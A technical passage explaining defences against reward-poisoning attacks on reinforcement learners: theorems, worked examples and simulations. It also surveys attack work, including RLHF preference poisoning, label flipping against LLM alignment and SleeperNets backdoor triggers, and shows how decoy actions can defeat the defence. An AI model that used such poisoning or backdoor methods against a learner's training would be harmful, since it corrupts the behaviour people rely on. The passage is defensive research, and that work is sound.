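The condition can fail only in unusual circumstances. The defence policy's alignments are never negative, so for the condition to fail, the target policy must have a positive alignment with some tied pair, meaning that it overlaps more with that pair's neighbour than with itself. With only one tied pair, this does no harm, because a target policy with a positive alignment passes the defender's test and becomes the defence policy. Failure therefore requires at least two tied pairs, one with which the target policy has a negative alignment, which rules it out, and another with which it has a positive alignment and on which the defence policy does worse. A defender can compute all the alignments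 and check the condition before relying on it.

### How far the defence falls short of the best policy

A policy's shortfall is the true score of the best policy minus its own true score. The preprint calls this attack influence and bounds it in two theorems. The 2023 article omits both theorems, along with Theorem 4, and leaves a full theory of the shortfall for future research. Readers can check the results because the preprint includes complete proofs, but the results don't have the same standing as the floor, which appears in both versions.

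Theorem 2 assumes the alignment condition. It uses a number ζ, which is the largest value of

[ alignment of π − alignment of the defence policy ] / [ alignment of the defence policy − alignment of the target policy ]

over all tied pairs and all deterministic policies π. With one tied pair, we can picture the policies on a line, ordered by alignment. The target policy is on the left, the defence policy is further right, and the policy with the highest alignment is at the right-hand end. The fraction ζ/(1 + ζ) is the part of the line that still lies to the right of the defence policy. The theorem states that

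shortfall of the defence policy ≤ max { g, ζ/(1 + ζ) · (shortfall of the target policy + ε) + g − ε }

The proof compares how much each policy's score changes when the attack is undone. Write c(π) for the true score of π minus its poisoned score, which is the sum of the alignments of π weighted by the multipliers, and π* for the best policy. By the definition of ζ, for every tied pair the best policy's alignment exceeds the defence policy's by at most ζ times the amount by which the defence policy's exceeds the target policy's. Multiplying by α(s, a) and adding up gives

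c(π*) − c(defence) ≤ ζ · [ c(defence) − c(π†) ]

Adding ζ · [ c(π*) − c(defence) ] to both sides and dividing by 1 + ζ gives

c(π*) − c(defence) ≤ ζ/(1 + ζ) · [ c(π*) − c(π†) ]

We get the bound by converting these changes back into true scores and using the fact that the best policy's poisoned score is at least ε below the target policy's. If the target policy is the best policy, the alignment condition limits the shortfall to g, which is the other term in the maximum.

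Applying the theorem to the two running examples gives the following figures.

| | Three actions | Four-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of the target policy | 7 | 0.76 |
| Poisoned score given up, g | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| ζ/(1 + ζ) | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Upper bound on the defence policy's shortfall | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| Actual shortfall of the defence policy | 2.67 | 0.31 |

The bound is close to the actual shortfall in the chain example but looser in the three-action example. In the latter, the attack lowered the rewards for both A and C. The best policy takes only A, but the bound allows for a policy that would gain fully from undoing both changes. If the true rewards had been 10, 5 and 7, so that the attacker lowered only A, the bound and the actual shortfall would both be 2.67.

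The defender can compute ζ and g but not the target policy's shortfall, which depends on the true rewards. Theorem 2 therefore limits the loss to a fraction of an unknown amount. If an undefended learner would have lost a million, the bound for the three-action example still allows a defended learner to lose half a million.

The factor of one half holds whenever actions don't affect the next state. Suppose the attacker lowers the reward of one good action by a and raises the reward of the target action by a. An undefended learner misses the good action's hidden reward and also receives less from the target action than the table shows, so it loses about 2a. The defence policy earns what the table shows, so it avoids the loss on the target action. It still doesn't collect the hidden reward, so it loses about a, half as much.

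Theorem 3 of the preprint extends this to actions that have a small effect on the next state. Let β be the largest change in the share of time spent in any state when the learner switches from the target policy to a neighbour. Let μ_min be the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state, and let x = β/μ_min². If x is at most 1, the alignment condition holds automatically, and the factor is at most

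(1 + 2x) / (2 + x)

This equals 1/2 when x is 0 and rises to 1 when x is 1, where the theorem gives no proportional reduction. The requirement on x is so strict that Theorem 3 is useful only where the learner has almost no influence on which states it visits. In the chain, β is about 0.56 and μ_min is 0.033, so x is over 500 and Theorem 3 doesn't apply, even though Theorem 2 gives a factor of 0.41. With 18 states, as in the grid world, μ_min can't exceed 1/18, so β would have to be below about 0.003 for Theorem 3 to apply.

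Banihashem and colleagues also prove that no other defence can improve on one half in general. Their example has a single state, a target action with a poisoned reward of ε, and k other actions with a poisoned reward of 0. Any policy takes at least one of the k actions with probability 1/k or less. Suppose the attacker lowered that action's reward from η to 0 and raised the target action's reward from −η + ε to ε. With k = 100 and η = 1,000, the learner scores at most 10 and falls at least 990 short of the optimum, while the target policy falls almost 2,000 short. The ratio of these shortfalls can come arbitrarily close to one half, and adding a constant to the bound doesn't help because η can be arbitrarily large.

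This example needs many tied actions, so that the learner can't tell which of their rewards the attacker lowered. With only one, the learner can tell, and a different policy does much better than the defence policy.

### Minimizing regret instead

Maximizing the lowest score is one of two common ways to choose a policy when the rewards are uncertain. The other, minimax regret, chooses the policy whose largest regret over all possible rewards is smallest. A policy's regret under a given reward is the gap between its score and the best achievable score. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that maximizing the lowest score leads to conservative policies. Under minimax regret, a low score counts against a policy only if another policy would have scored higher under the same reward.

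To see the difference here, take two actions with poisoned rewards of 7 for A and 8 for the target B, and a margin of 1. The possible true rewards are 7 + a and 8 − a, with a ≥ 0. If the learner takes B with probability q, its score is

7 + q + a (1 − 2q)

When a is above 1/2, A is truly the better action and the regret is q(2a − 1), which grows without limit as a increases unless q is zero. When a is below 1/2, B is better and the regret is (1 − q)(1 − 2a), which is at most 1.

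| Policy | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always B (the target) | −∞ | ∞ |
| A or B with equal chance (the defence policy) | 7.5 | ∞ |
| Always A | 7 | 1 |

Minimizing regret means always taking A, whereas maximizing the lowest score means mixing A and B equally. Always taking A scores a − 1/2 more than the equal mix, so its advantage grows with the size of the attack. At worst, when nobody changed the table, it scores half a point less. If the true rewards are 10 and 5, always taking A scores 10 and the equal mix scores 7.5. In this example, a defender with good reason to suspect an attack would do better to minimize regret. The equal mix makes sense for a learner that needs a certain absolute score, say 7.5 to cover its costs.

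With two tied actions, minimax regret no longer gives an answer. Return to poisoned rewards of 7, 8 and 7, and suppose the attacker lowered only A, by a. If the learner takes A with probability p and B with probability q, its regret for large a is

a (1 − p + q) − q

This regret stays bounded as a grows only if p is 1, so the learner must always take A. But the attacker may instead have lowered only C, and then, by the same argument, the learner must always take C. No policy does both, so every policy has unbounded regret. Regret therefore can't rank the policies, although the lowest score still can.

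Regan and Boutilier avoid this problem by assuming a bounded set of rewards, which also works here. If neither a nor b can exceed a cap M, and M is at least 2, the policy with the smallest maximum regret never chooses B and chooses A and C equally often. When the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, this policy falls short of the best by 0.5, compared with 2.67 for the defence policy. But its guarantee is weak because its regret can be as large as M/2, so the guarantee is useful only if the defender has a believable cap.

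Regan and Boutilier's experiments favour regret. They generated 20 random decision problems with ten states and five actions, in which the program knew only a range for each reward and could ask yes-or-no questions to narrow the ranges. After each answer, they compared the policies from both criteria with the best policy under the true rewards. The minimax-regret policies came much closer and were nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions. Some of that advantage came from better questions, since the regret calculation also guided the choice of questions. The true rewards were also random, whereas in a poisoning attack an opponent has made a bad policy look good.

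Minimax regret is also much harder to compute. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The paper's method first lists every policy that is optimal for some possible reward. For problems with 64 states, this step took about a second on average when two numbers determined the reward function, and about 22 hours when eight did. By contrast, the linear program for the lowest score took under two seconds on a chain of 100 states.

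### Whether the unbounded set makes the defence too cautious

Xu and Mannor also warn that worst-case planning can produce overly conservative policies. The objection seems especially strong here because the consistent set includes attacks of any size. A defender rarely believes that an action with a displayed reward of 8 might really be worth −1,000,000, and it seems wrong to let such possibilities determine the policy.

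The two-action example is a simple test of this objection. Suppose the defender is sure that a is at most M. For q up to 1/2, the lowest score is still 7 + q, so the learner should raise q to at least 1/2. Beyond that point the worst case is a = M, and the lowest score is

7 + M + q (1 − 2M)

This decreases in q if M is above 1/2 and increases if M is below 1/2. The equal mix therefore remains the best choice for every cap above 1/2, including no cap at all. For a cap below 1/2, the learner should always take B. (At exactly 1/2, any q from 1/2 to 1 gives the same lowest score.)

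The value 1/2 is also where the true rewards of A and B are equal. A cap changes the defence policy only if it is so tight that B is the better action under every remaining possibility, in which case the learner can safely follow the attacker's target. For example, a defender who knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 10 can rule out any a above 3, but should still mix A and B equally.

Likewise, the chain's linear program produces the same defence policy for any cap on the multiplier above about 0.19, the value at which the tied neighbour's true score equals the target policy's. With more tied pairs, the threshold depends on how the cap combines their multipliers. In the three-action example, the threshold is 1/3 if the cap applies to a and b separately and 2/3 if it applies to their sum.

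So in these examples, attacks of ordinary size are enough to justify the defence's caution. Ruling out very large attacks does, however, give the defender more intermediate choices. Xu and Mannor study the trade-off between a policy's score under a reference model and its worst-case score, and compute all the policies for which neither score can rise without the other falling. If the poisoned table is the reference model and there is no cap on the attack, only two policies in the two-action example qualify. Always taking B scores 8 under the reference model and −∞ in the worst case, while the equal mix scores 7.5 on both. With a cap of 2, every policy that takes B at least half the time qualifies. Taking B three quarters of the time, for instance, scores 7.75 if the table is genuine and at least 6.75 otherwise.

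The objection is stronger against the worst-case standard itself. Suppose the defender has beliefs about the size of the attack, a, with mean m. The expected score is then 7 + m + q (1 − 2m), so the learner should always take B if m is below 1/2 and always take A if m is above 1/2. The equal mix does as well only if m is exactly 1/2. A defender with any usable information about the attack's likely size can therefore expect a higher score from another policy, but must accept a lower guaranteed minimum score. Banihashem and colleagues do not model such information and suggest a Bayesian version of the defence as future work.

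## What the defender must know about the attacker's cost

The guarantees so far hold if the attacker minimizes the Euclidean distance between the true and poisoned rewards, and if the defender knows this. Banihashem and colleagues (2023) also consider other cost functions and a defender who has only a list of costs the attacker might be minimizing. The consistent set then contains every true reward that would have led to the observed table under at least one cost on the list. A longer list can only enlarge this set and weaken the guarantee.

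Most of the results concern p-norms. To compute a p-norm, you raise the size of each change to the power p, add these up and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and in the limit the norm equals the size of that change.

The value of p affects which rewards the attacker alters. In the four-state chain, the Euclidean attack alters four rewards by a total of 1.61. An attacker who minimized that total would alter only the reward for going right in state 4, raising it by 1.18.

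The table lists the results for each kind of knowledge. The last column applies them to the three-action example, where the learner sees rewards of 7, 8 and 7.

| What the defender knows about the cost | Is a minimum score guaranteed? | Finding the best policy | Best guarantee for 7, 8, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it may be constant | Never | – | None |
| Largest single change | For some tables only | NP-hard | 7 |
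| A p-norm with unknown finite p | Always | NP-hard | 7 |
| Sum of absolute changes | Always | Polynomial time | 7 |
| Euclidean distance | Always | Polynomial time | 22/3 |

### Costs that reveal too little

If every edit costs the attacker the same regardless of its size, any reward table that installs the target policy is a least-cost attack, whatever the true rewards were. The defender therefore can't use the observed table to rule out any true rewards. Whatever policy the defender chooses, the true reward for every action it takes could be minus a million or lower. Banihashem and colleagues conclude that a defence needs some assumption about the attacker.

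An attacker who minimizes the largest change to any single reward gives the defender some information, but sometimes not enough. If one reward has to change by x, the attacker can change all the others by up to x without increasing the largest change.

Banihashem and colleagues show the consequences with one state and four actions. The poisoned rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0), the first action is the target, and the margin is 1. For any positive x, the true rewards could have been

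(1 − x, x, −x, −x)

Under these rewards the target action leads the second action by 1 − 2x, so the attacker must widen the gap by 2x, which requires changing at least one of the two rewards by x or more. The observed table differs from the true one by exactly x in every entry, so no successful attack can have a smaller maximum change. The attacker did not need to raise the last two rewards from −x to 0, but doing so did not increase the maximum change.

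If a policy takes the four actions with probabilities p₁ to p₄, its true score is

p₁ + x (2p₂ − 1)

The three non-target actions look identical in the poisoned table, so any of them could be the good one. Every policy takes at least one of them no more than a third of the time. If that action is the good one, the bracketed term is at most −1/3, so the score falls without limit as x grows.

With only two tied actions, as in the 7, 8, 7 example, one policy still guarantees a score of at least 7. The learner splits its choices evenly between A and C, so a gain of x on one at worst cancels a loss of x on the other. Always taking A has no such guarantee, because the attacker may have raised A's reward for no reason.

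### Never taking the target's actions

For every finite p, unnecessary changes to the rewards raise the attacker's cost. This is enough for Banihashem and colleagues to prove that any policy that never takes the target policy's actions scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones.

The proof starts from the claim that a least-cost attacker never raises the reward of a non-target action. Suppose it did so for action a in state s. Undoing that change would leave the target policy's score the same, because the target policy never takes a in s. It would lower the score of the neighbour that takes a in s and leave the other neighbours' scores unchanged. The target policy would therefore still beat every neighbour by the margin, and the attack would have a lower cost, so the original can't have been a least-cost attack.

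Non-target actions are therefore worth at least what the table shows. A policy that takes only these actions earns at least the reward expected from the table, which proves the result.

The argument requires only that the cost fall whenever the attacker undoes a change. It doesn't depend on the size of the margin or the value of p, and it also works if the attacker minimizes the number of altered entries. It would even work if the attacker minimized the largest single change, provided the attacker broke ties by avoiding needless edits. The defender can find the best policy of this kind by deleting the target action in each state and planning as usual with the remaining actions.

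In the 7, 8, 7 example, the learner can take A, C or any mixture of the two and is guaranteed 7, which is what it earns if the table was not tampered with. This is less than the 22/3 from an equal split over all three actions. But if the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, the attack lowered both A and C, so the learner earns 10 from A or 9 from C.

The guarantee of 22/3 also depends on the attacker using Euclidean distance. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 17, −32 and 17, and the attacker uses p = 1.5. The least-cost attack lowers A and C by 10 each and raises B by 40, so the poisoned rewards are again 7, 8 and 7. The equal split earns 2/3, while a policy that avoids B earns 17.

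The smaller p is, the more the attacker concentrates the change on B. When A and C each fall by t, B rises by 2^(1/(p−1)) · t, which is 4t at p = 1.5 and 1,024t at p = 1.1. Any policy that sometimes takes B therefore has an unlimited loss for some finite p. If the defender doesn't know p, the best guarantee it can get is 7.

Never taking the target's actions works very badly in the chain. With only two actions, the learner must always go left, and it spends 82% of its discounted time in state 1, where the reward is −2.5 per step. The guarantee is −2.02, far below the −0.42 that an undefended learner gets.

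The learner can choose a much better policy under the same uncertainty about p. The chain has a single tied pair, so p affects the size of each reward change but not its direction. The attacker could have raised only the rewards for going right in states 3 and 4. A learner that goes left in those two states and right in the others avoids both of those actions, so its worst-case score is its poisoned score of −0.03. This is also the best policy under the true rewards, with a score of 0.34.

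### Why the best policy is hard to find when p is unknown

When many pairs are tied, the direction of a change can depend on how the attacker combined them, and there are many combinations to check. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the best worst-case score is at least the target policy's poisoned score. Since no policy has a higher poisoned score than the target policy, and no policy's worst-case score exceeds its own poisoned score, this amounts to deciding whether the target policy is safe to follow.

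The proof turns 3SAT, a known hard problem, into this question. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. For n variables and m clauses, Banihashem and colleagues construct a decision problem with 4n + m + 4 states and 2n + 1 tied pairs.

Each tied pair has a multiplier. One multiplier serves as a reference, and each variable has two others. A variable is true if its first multiplier is about equal to the reference and its second is zero, and false if these values are reversed.

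When p is very large, the attacker changes the target policy's rewards in all these states by nearly the same amount, and the multipliers determine only whether each reward goes up or down. The target policy's true score minus its poisoned score is then a weighted sum of +1s and −1s, one for each state. The main contributions, up to a positive scale factor, are as follows.

- One state always contributes 6n² + m − 1/2.
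- The states that check the variables contribute −6n² in total if every variable is clearly true or false, and too much for the sum to be negative otherwise.
- Each clause has a state that contributes −1 if the clause is true and +1 if it is false.

If all the clauses are true, the sum is −1/2. A single false clause raises it to 3/2. The three remaining states have too little weight to change the sign. A negative sum means the attacker could scale up the change and make the target policy's true score arbitrarily low. The target policy is therefore safe exactly when no assignment of true and false values satisfies all the clauses. The rest of the proof shows that smaller values of p can't produce a negative sum when the clauses are unsatisfiable.

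This rules out a fast method that works for every table, unless 3SAT has one too. It doesn't show that typical tables are hard, and it doesn't rule out good approximations. The chain and the three-action example are easy to solve by hand. Even in hard cases, the defender can quickly find a policy with some guarantee by deleting the target's actions. Finding the policy with the best guarantee may take too long, and the chain shows that the gap between the two guarantees can be large.

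### A test for the sum of absolute changes

If the defender knows that the attacker minimizes the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards, the problem becomes easy again. Every unit of change adds the same amount to this sum, so the attacker changes only the rewards where a unit does most to achieve the required margins. The defender can work out which actions' rewards the attacker might have raised and avoid those actions.

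The test uses the directions D(s, a) from the Euclidean case. For each state-action pair, the defender looks for non-negative multipliers α on the tied pairs such that the table

Σ α(s, a) · D(s, a)

has the value −1 at the pair in question and values between −1 and 1 everywhere else. This is a linear program. If it has a solution, the attacker may have raised that reward by any amount, and the defender excludes the action in that state. If not, the true reward is at least as high as the one in the table. The defence policy is the best policy for the poisoned table that uses only the remaining actions.

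The sum can't be negative for a non-target action, so the test never excludes one, and the learner always has an action left to take. For 7, 8, 7, multipliers of 1/2 and 1/2 give (1/2, −1, 1/2), so the test excludes B and the guarantee is 7.

In the chain, the test excludes only going right in state 4. The best remaining policy goes right in states 1 to 3 and left in state 4, and is guaranteed a score of at least −0.03. But the attacker in that example minimized Euclidean distance, and the policy's true score is −0.06, below the guarantee. The error is small only because the attack was small. With a multiplier of 100 instead of 1.23, the table would have looked the same, but the true score would have been about −2.2.

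The opposite mistake can also hurt the learner. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 10, 3 and 9. An attacker who minimizes the sum of absolute changes can raise only B, to 11. A defender who assumes Euclidean distance sees 10, 11 and 9, finds only A tied, and mixes A and B equally. The supposed guarantee is 10.5, but the learner earns 6.5.

### Do attackers minimize a known cost?

The main argument for assuming that the attacker changes as little as possible is that changes take effort and increase the risk of exposure. Recent attack research still makes this assumption. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker reverses as few of these choices as possible to bring the trained policy close to a target.

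*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method that takes an existing poisoned dataset and finds another that produces the same reward function with fewer flipped labels. This makes it easier for future attackers to minimize their cost. But it also means that earlier attacks flipped more labels than they needed to, which is evidence against assuming that attackers already minimize cost.

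Even an attacker who minimizes cost may not minimize a p-norm. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that an attacker of a restaurant recommendation service can't overwrite real customers' ratings, but can add ratings from fake accounts. The cost depends on how many real ratings there are. Lowering an average of 4 stars to 3 takes 50 fake one-star ratings if there are 100 real ratings, but only 5 if there are 10. Both changes are the same size under a p-norm. The guarantee for never taking the target's actions would still hold, since undoing a change still reduces the number of fake ratings needed, but the Euclidean guarantee might not.

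An attack can be detectable even if it changes the rewards little in total. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) studies attacks on learners with a single state. It finds that this is true of most existing attacks, which lower the rewards of non-target actions so sharply that a statistical test can reveal them. A stealthy attacker has to limit how far it lowers these rewards, and in some environments it can't succeed.

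Computing the smallest edit also requires knowledge that the attacker may lack. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, consider an attacker who doesn't know the transition probabilities and estimates the best edit from samples while the learner trains. The attacker tries to keep the squared change small, but Li and colleagues leave open whether the method converges. The attacker also falsifies some of the states the learner observes, with a weight setting how much of the attack falls on states rather than rewards. A defender who trusted the transitions would then compute the wrong directions D. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites attacks that achieved targeted goals on a limited budget without knowing the environment or the learning algorithm.

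Other attackers don't try to make the smallest edit. The attacker in Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' work chooses the rewards that give the target policy the largest lead within fixed bounds. It incurs a cost only when the learner departs from the target policy, which soon becomes rare, so it has little reason to keep each edit small. The attacker in *SleeperNets* (2024) plants a hidden trigger and wants the learner to behave optimally whenever the trigger is absent. *SleeperNets* proves that adding a fixed bonus at a fixed rate fails to achieve this in some environments, so an attacker with this goal can't choose its rewards by size alone.

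McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, criticize the premise, writing that it is "unrealistic to assume the victim knows the attacker's exact algorithm". This overstates what the defence requires, since the defender needs to know what the attacker minimizes but not how. They also write that the defence can't be computed efficiently, which is wrong for Euclidean distance. The attacker in their own model maximizes its own reward using any manipulation from a set it considers stealthy, with no preference for small changes within that set. The defender must then know the set instead of a cost function.

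The effect of a departure from the premise depends on which rewards the attacker raises. According to Wang and colleagues, most attacks on single-state learners lower the rewards of non-target actions. If an attacker does only that, the table understates some rewards and overstates none, so every policy earns at least its poisoned score. The Euclidean guarantee then holds even if the attack changed the rewards far more than necessary.

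A tiny departure from the attack the defender assumes can break the guarantee if the attacker also raises the target action's reward. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 10, 3 and 9, and B is the target. If the attacker shows 7, 8 and 6.99 instead of 7, 8 and 7, the total change increases by only about 0.05%, but C is no longer tied with A. A defender who assumes Euclidean distance therefore treats 6.99 as C's true reward and mixes A and B equally. The learner expects at least 7.5 but earns 6.5. Never taking B still works here, because the attacker hasn't raised the reward of A or C.

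An attacker can defeat that policy too by adding a decoy, a fourth action D with a true reward of 0. The attacker shows rewards of 6.99 for A and C, 8 for B and 7 for D. A learner using the Euclidean defence now mixes B and D equally. It expects at least 7.5 but earns 1.5, less than the 3 it would get by following the attacker's target. A learner that avoids B chooses D, expects at least 7 and earns 0. This attack requires a total change of 9.33, compared with 6.16 for the smallest attack.

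## The assumed margin, false alarms and noisy rewards

The guarantees so far rely on the defender knowing the margin ε, the lead over every other policy that the attacker requires for the target policy. In practice the defender may know neither the margin nor whether anyone altered the rewards. Banihashem and colleagues therefore give the defender an assumed margin, ε_max, which is an upper bound on the attacker's real one. The attacker again minimizes Euclidean distance, and the learner solves

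maximize over policies π: the minimum of ⟨ψ, R⟩ over all R that a least-cost attack with some margin between 0 and ε_max would have turned into R̂

Having to guard against attacks with many different margins does not weaken the defence if the attacker changed the rewards, because the learner can then read the margin from the poisoned table.

### Reading the margin off the table

Each neighbour policy falls short of the target policy by some gap under the rewards the learner sees. The smallest of these gaps is

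ε̂ = ρ̂(π†) − (the highest poisoned score of any neighbour)

The defender can compute ε̂ directly. If the attacker changed any reward at all, ε̂ equals the attacker's margin.

A successful attack makes every gap at least ε. If every gap were strictly larger than ε, the attacker could have moved the whole reward table slightly back towards the true rewards and still kept every gap at least ε. That edit would have been smaller, so the original can't have been the smallest. At least one gap must therefore be exactly ε. The 2023 article derives the same result from the KKT conditions.

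The argument also works for any other p-norm, including the one that measures the largest single change, because moving the table a tenth of the way back reduces each of these distances by a tenth.

In the three-action example, the learner sees rewards of 7, 8 and 7, so the second action beats each of the others by 1. If someone poisoned these rewards, they used a margin of 1.

- A margin above ε̂ is impossible, because the attack would have made even the smallest gap larger than it is.
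- With a margin below ε̂, the attacker can't have changed anything, because a change would have left some gap equal to that margin. The table must show the true rewards.
- With a margin of exactly ε̂, the possible true rewards form the same cone as when the defender knows the margin.

The table is the tip of the cone, so margins below ε̂ add nothing to the cone. If the assumed margin is at least ε̂, the consistent set is thus the cone for ε̂, and the defender solves the same linear program as before. If the assumed margin is below ε̂, the set contains only the table, and the linear program has no added constraints. Both versions of the work prove these results for Euclidean distance. The 2023 article adds that its results for other cost functions also hold when the defender uses the smaller of ε_max and ε̂ as the margin.

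### An all-or-nothing choice

The assumed margin matters only through whether it reaches the smallest gap, which leaves four cases.

| Did the attacker change the rewards? | Assumed margin | Policy the learner adopts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | At least the smallest gap | Defence policy | Same protection as with a known margin |
| Yes | Below the smallest gap | Target policy | No protection |
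| No | Below the smallest gap | Best policy | No loss |
| No | At least the smallest gap | Defence policy | False alarm: the learner abandons the best policy |

Assuming a margin that is slightly too low gives no partial protection. For the table 7, 8, 7, a defender who assumes a margin of at most 1 mixes the three actions equally, as does one who assumes at most a million. A defender who assumes at most 0.99 always takes B. If the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, the learner then scores 3 instead of the 22/3 it would average by mixing equally.

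When the assumed margin is high enough, the guaranteed minimum score is also the same as before. Banihashem and colleagues, in their 2021 preprint, extend their upper bound on the shortfall to this case under the same condition on alignments.

A defender can compute the smallest gap before choosing an assumed margin, so the choice amounts to deciding whether to treat this particular table as poisoned. A defender who always wants protection can set the assumed margin to infinity, which requires no information about the attacker's margin. The defender still doesn't know whether an attack took place. The smallest gap can't settle this because clean tables have one too, although several gaps of exactly the same size would be a reason for suspicion.

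### The price of a false alarm

Suppose that nobody has tampered with the rewards, which are 10, 3 and 9 for actions A, B and C, and the defender assumes a margin of at most 2. A is the best action, and the smallest gap is 1, between A and C. Because 1 is less than 2, the defender has to allow for an attacker promoting A. For example, an attacker would have turned true rewards of 9, 3 and 10 into the same rewards. The learner therefore takes A and C half the time each and scores 9.5. Always taking A would have scored 10, so the false alarm lowers the score by 0.5. With an assumed margin below 1, the learner would have kept A.

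On a clean table, the learner loses g, the score that the defence policy gives up under the rewards shown. With a single state and k tied actions, g is k/(k + 1) times the smallest gap, as shown earlier. A false alarm happens only if that gap is at most the assumed margin, ε_max, so the loss here is always less than ε_max. Banihashem and colleagues note this limit in their seven-action example.

An infinite assumed margin removes the limit. If the clean rewards are 10, 3 and 3, A leads by 7, but the learner still takes each action a third of the time and loses 14/3, or about 4.67. A defender that assumed a margin of at most 2 would have lost nothing, because it would have ruled out an attacker who requires a lead of 7.

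If there are several states and the learner's actions don't affect which one comes next, the losses in each state add up. In a clean table of irregular numbers, usually only one pair has the smallest gap, and the total loss is half that gap however many states there are. The smallest gap also tends to shrink as the number of states and actions grows. False alarms in such environments should therefore be common but cause little loss.

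When actions affect the next state, a false alarm can lower the learner's score by more than the assumed margin. In the four-state chain, for example, suppose the learner receives the true rewards and the defender assumes a margin of at most 0.2, the value Banihashem and colleagues used for their illustration. The best policy goes right in states 1 and 2 and left in states 3 and 4. Its closest competitor goes right in state 4 instead, and the gap between them is 0.199, just small enough to trigger the alarm. Solving the linear program for these rewards gives the following scores. The alignments are with the direction from the best policy to that competitor.

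| Policy | True score | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Closest competitor: right in state 4 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Always right | −0.42 | 0.18 |
| Defence policy | 0.09 | 0 |

The false alarm lowers the learner's score by 0.25, which is about three quarters of the available score and more than the assumed margin of 0.2. With a single state, the learner can protect itself by taking the competing action half the time. In the chain, even the competitor has a negative alignment, because it also spends most of its time in states 2 and 3, where the best policy earns its rewards. The learner has to move further from the best policy, so it goes right in state 4 and occasionally in state 3. An assumed margin of 0.19 would have avoided this loss and still covered the attack in the original example, which had a margin of 0.1.

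In every environment, the defender can compute g, the loss from a false alarm, before deciding. The loss from missing an attack has no limit and depends on rewards the defender can't see. This favours a high assumed margin wherever an attack is a real possibility.

A defender can compare the two policies more precisely with a rough estimate of the risk. For the table 10, 3, 9, the equal mix beats always taking A, on average, if the expected rise in A's reward is more than 0.5. This is the same threshold found earlier for a defender with beliefs about the attack's size. A 10% chance of an attack is enough if attacks raise A's reward by more than 5 on average.

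Banihashem and colleagues give no rule for choosing the assumed margin. They point out that a sensible choice would consider that a larger margin requires the attacker to make a larger edit. It would also have to allow for an attacker who anticipates the choice and sets a margin just above it.

### Simulations in two small environments

The simulations use two environments, Navigation and a grid world. In Navigation, the reward depends only on the current state. It is −2.5 in four states, 1 in two and 0 in three. The learner starts in a state with reward −2.5 and has two actions, each leading to a particular next state. In the grid world, the reward depends on the cell the learner tries to enter. It is −10 for a penalty cell, −1 for an ordinary cell and 2 for the goal. Once at the goal, the learner receives 0 per step. In both environments, every action fails 10% of the time and sends the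 learner to a random state instead.

| | Navigation | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| States | 9 | 18 |
| Actions | 2 | 4 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| True score of the target policy | −0.26 | −1.75 |
| True score of the best policy | 0.45 | −0.70 |

For each environment, Banihashem and colleagues fixed one target policy and ran the least-cost attack with margins from 0.1 to 0.9. They then computed the defence policy for assumed margins over the same range and measured its score under the true rewards. Whenever the assumed margin was at least as large as the attacker's, the defence policy scored well above the target policy.

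The results appear as heat maps without exact figures. The colour scales run up to about 0.3 for Navigation and about −0.8 for the grid world, so in the most favourable cases the defence recovered around four fifths of the lost score in Navigation and nine tenths in the grid world. Both are more than the three fifths it recovered in the chain.

The theorems already determine how high the assumed margin must be for the protection to start. For a given attack, every margin that is high enough leads to the same defence policy, and every lower one leads to the target policy. The sweep is therefore useful mainly for measuring how much of the loss the defence recovers, which the theory doesn't predict exactly.

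A second set of heat maps, in an appendix to the 2023 article, shows the minimum score the defender believes it has secured. This minimum is highest when the assumed margin is too low. The defender then treats the poisoned rewards as the true ones and expects the target policy's poisoned score, which the attacker inflates more when its own margin is larger. The supposed minimum reaches about 3 in Navigation and about 10 in the grid world, although no policy's true score exceeds 0.45 and −0.70 respectively. A high supposed minimum is therefore not evidence that the defender chose a good assumed margin.

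Treating the assumed margin as an upper bound rather than a best guess also matters. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, let the defender learn a margin over many rounds of play and treat each margin it chooses as exact. In their test on Navigation, overestimating the margin lowered the learner's score. An exact guess above the real margin contradicts the table, since the target policy doesn't lead by that much. An upper bound avoids this because it also allows the smaller margin that fits.

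The running times given earlier for longer versions of the chain are for this version of the defence, with an unknown margin.

### Noise before and after the attack

The defence relies on exact ties, but real reward tables contain errors. Banihashem and colleagues tested two kinds of error in both environments. In one test, they added random noise to the true rewards, then ran the attack on the noisy table, as if the attacker knew the rewards only imperfectly. In the other, they ran the attack on the true rewards, then added noise to the result, as if the learner had an imperfect record of the poisoned rewards. The noise was normally distributed, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.5, and each data point averages 100 runs. The attacker's margin was 0.1, and the assumed margin was infinite.

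The defence policy scored higher than the target policy in both tests, but noise added after the attack did more harm.

Noise added before the attack leaves the ties intact, because the learner still receives the exact result of an attack that changes the rewards as little as possible. The attack just starts from slightly noisy rewards, and all the guarantees hold for those. A policy's score under the true rewards differs from its score under the noisy ones only by the noise on the state-action pairs it uses, weighted by the time it spends on each.

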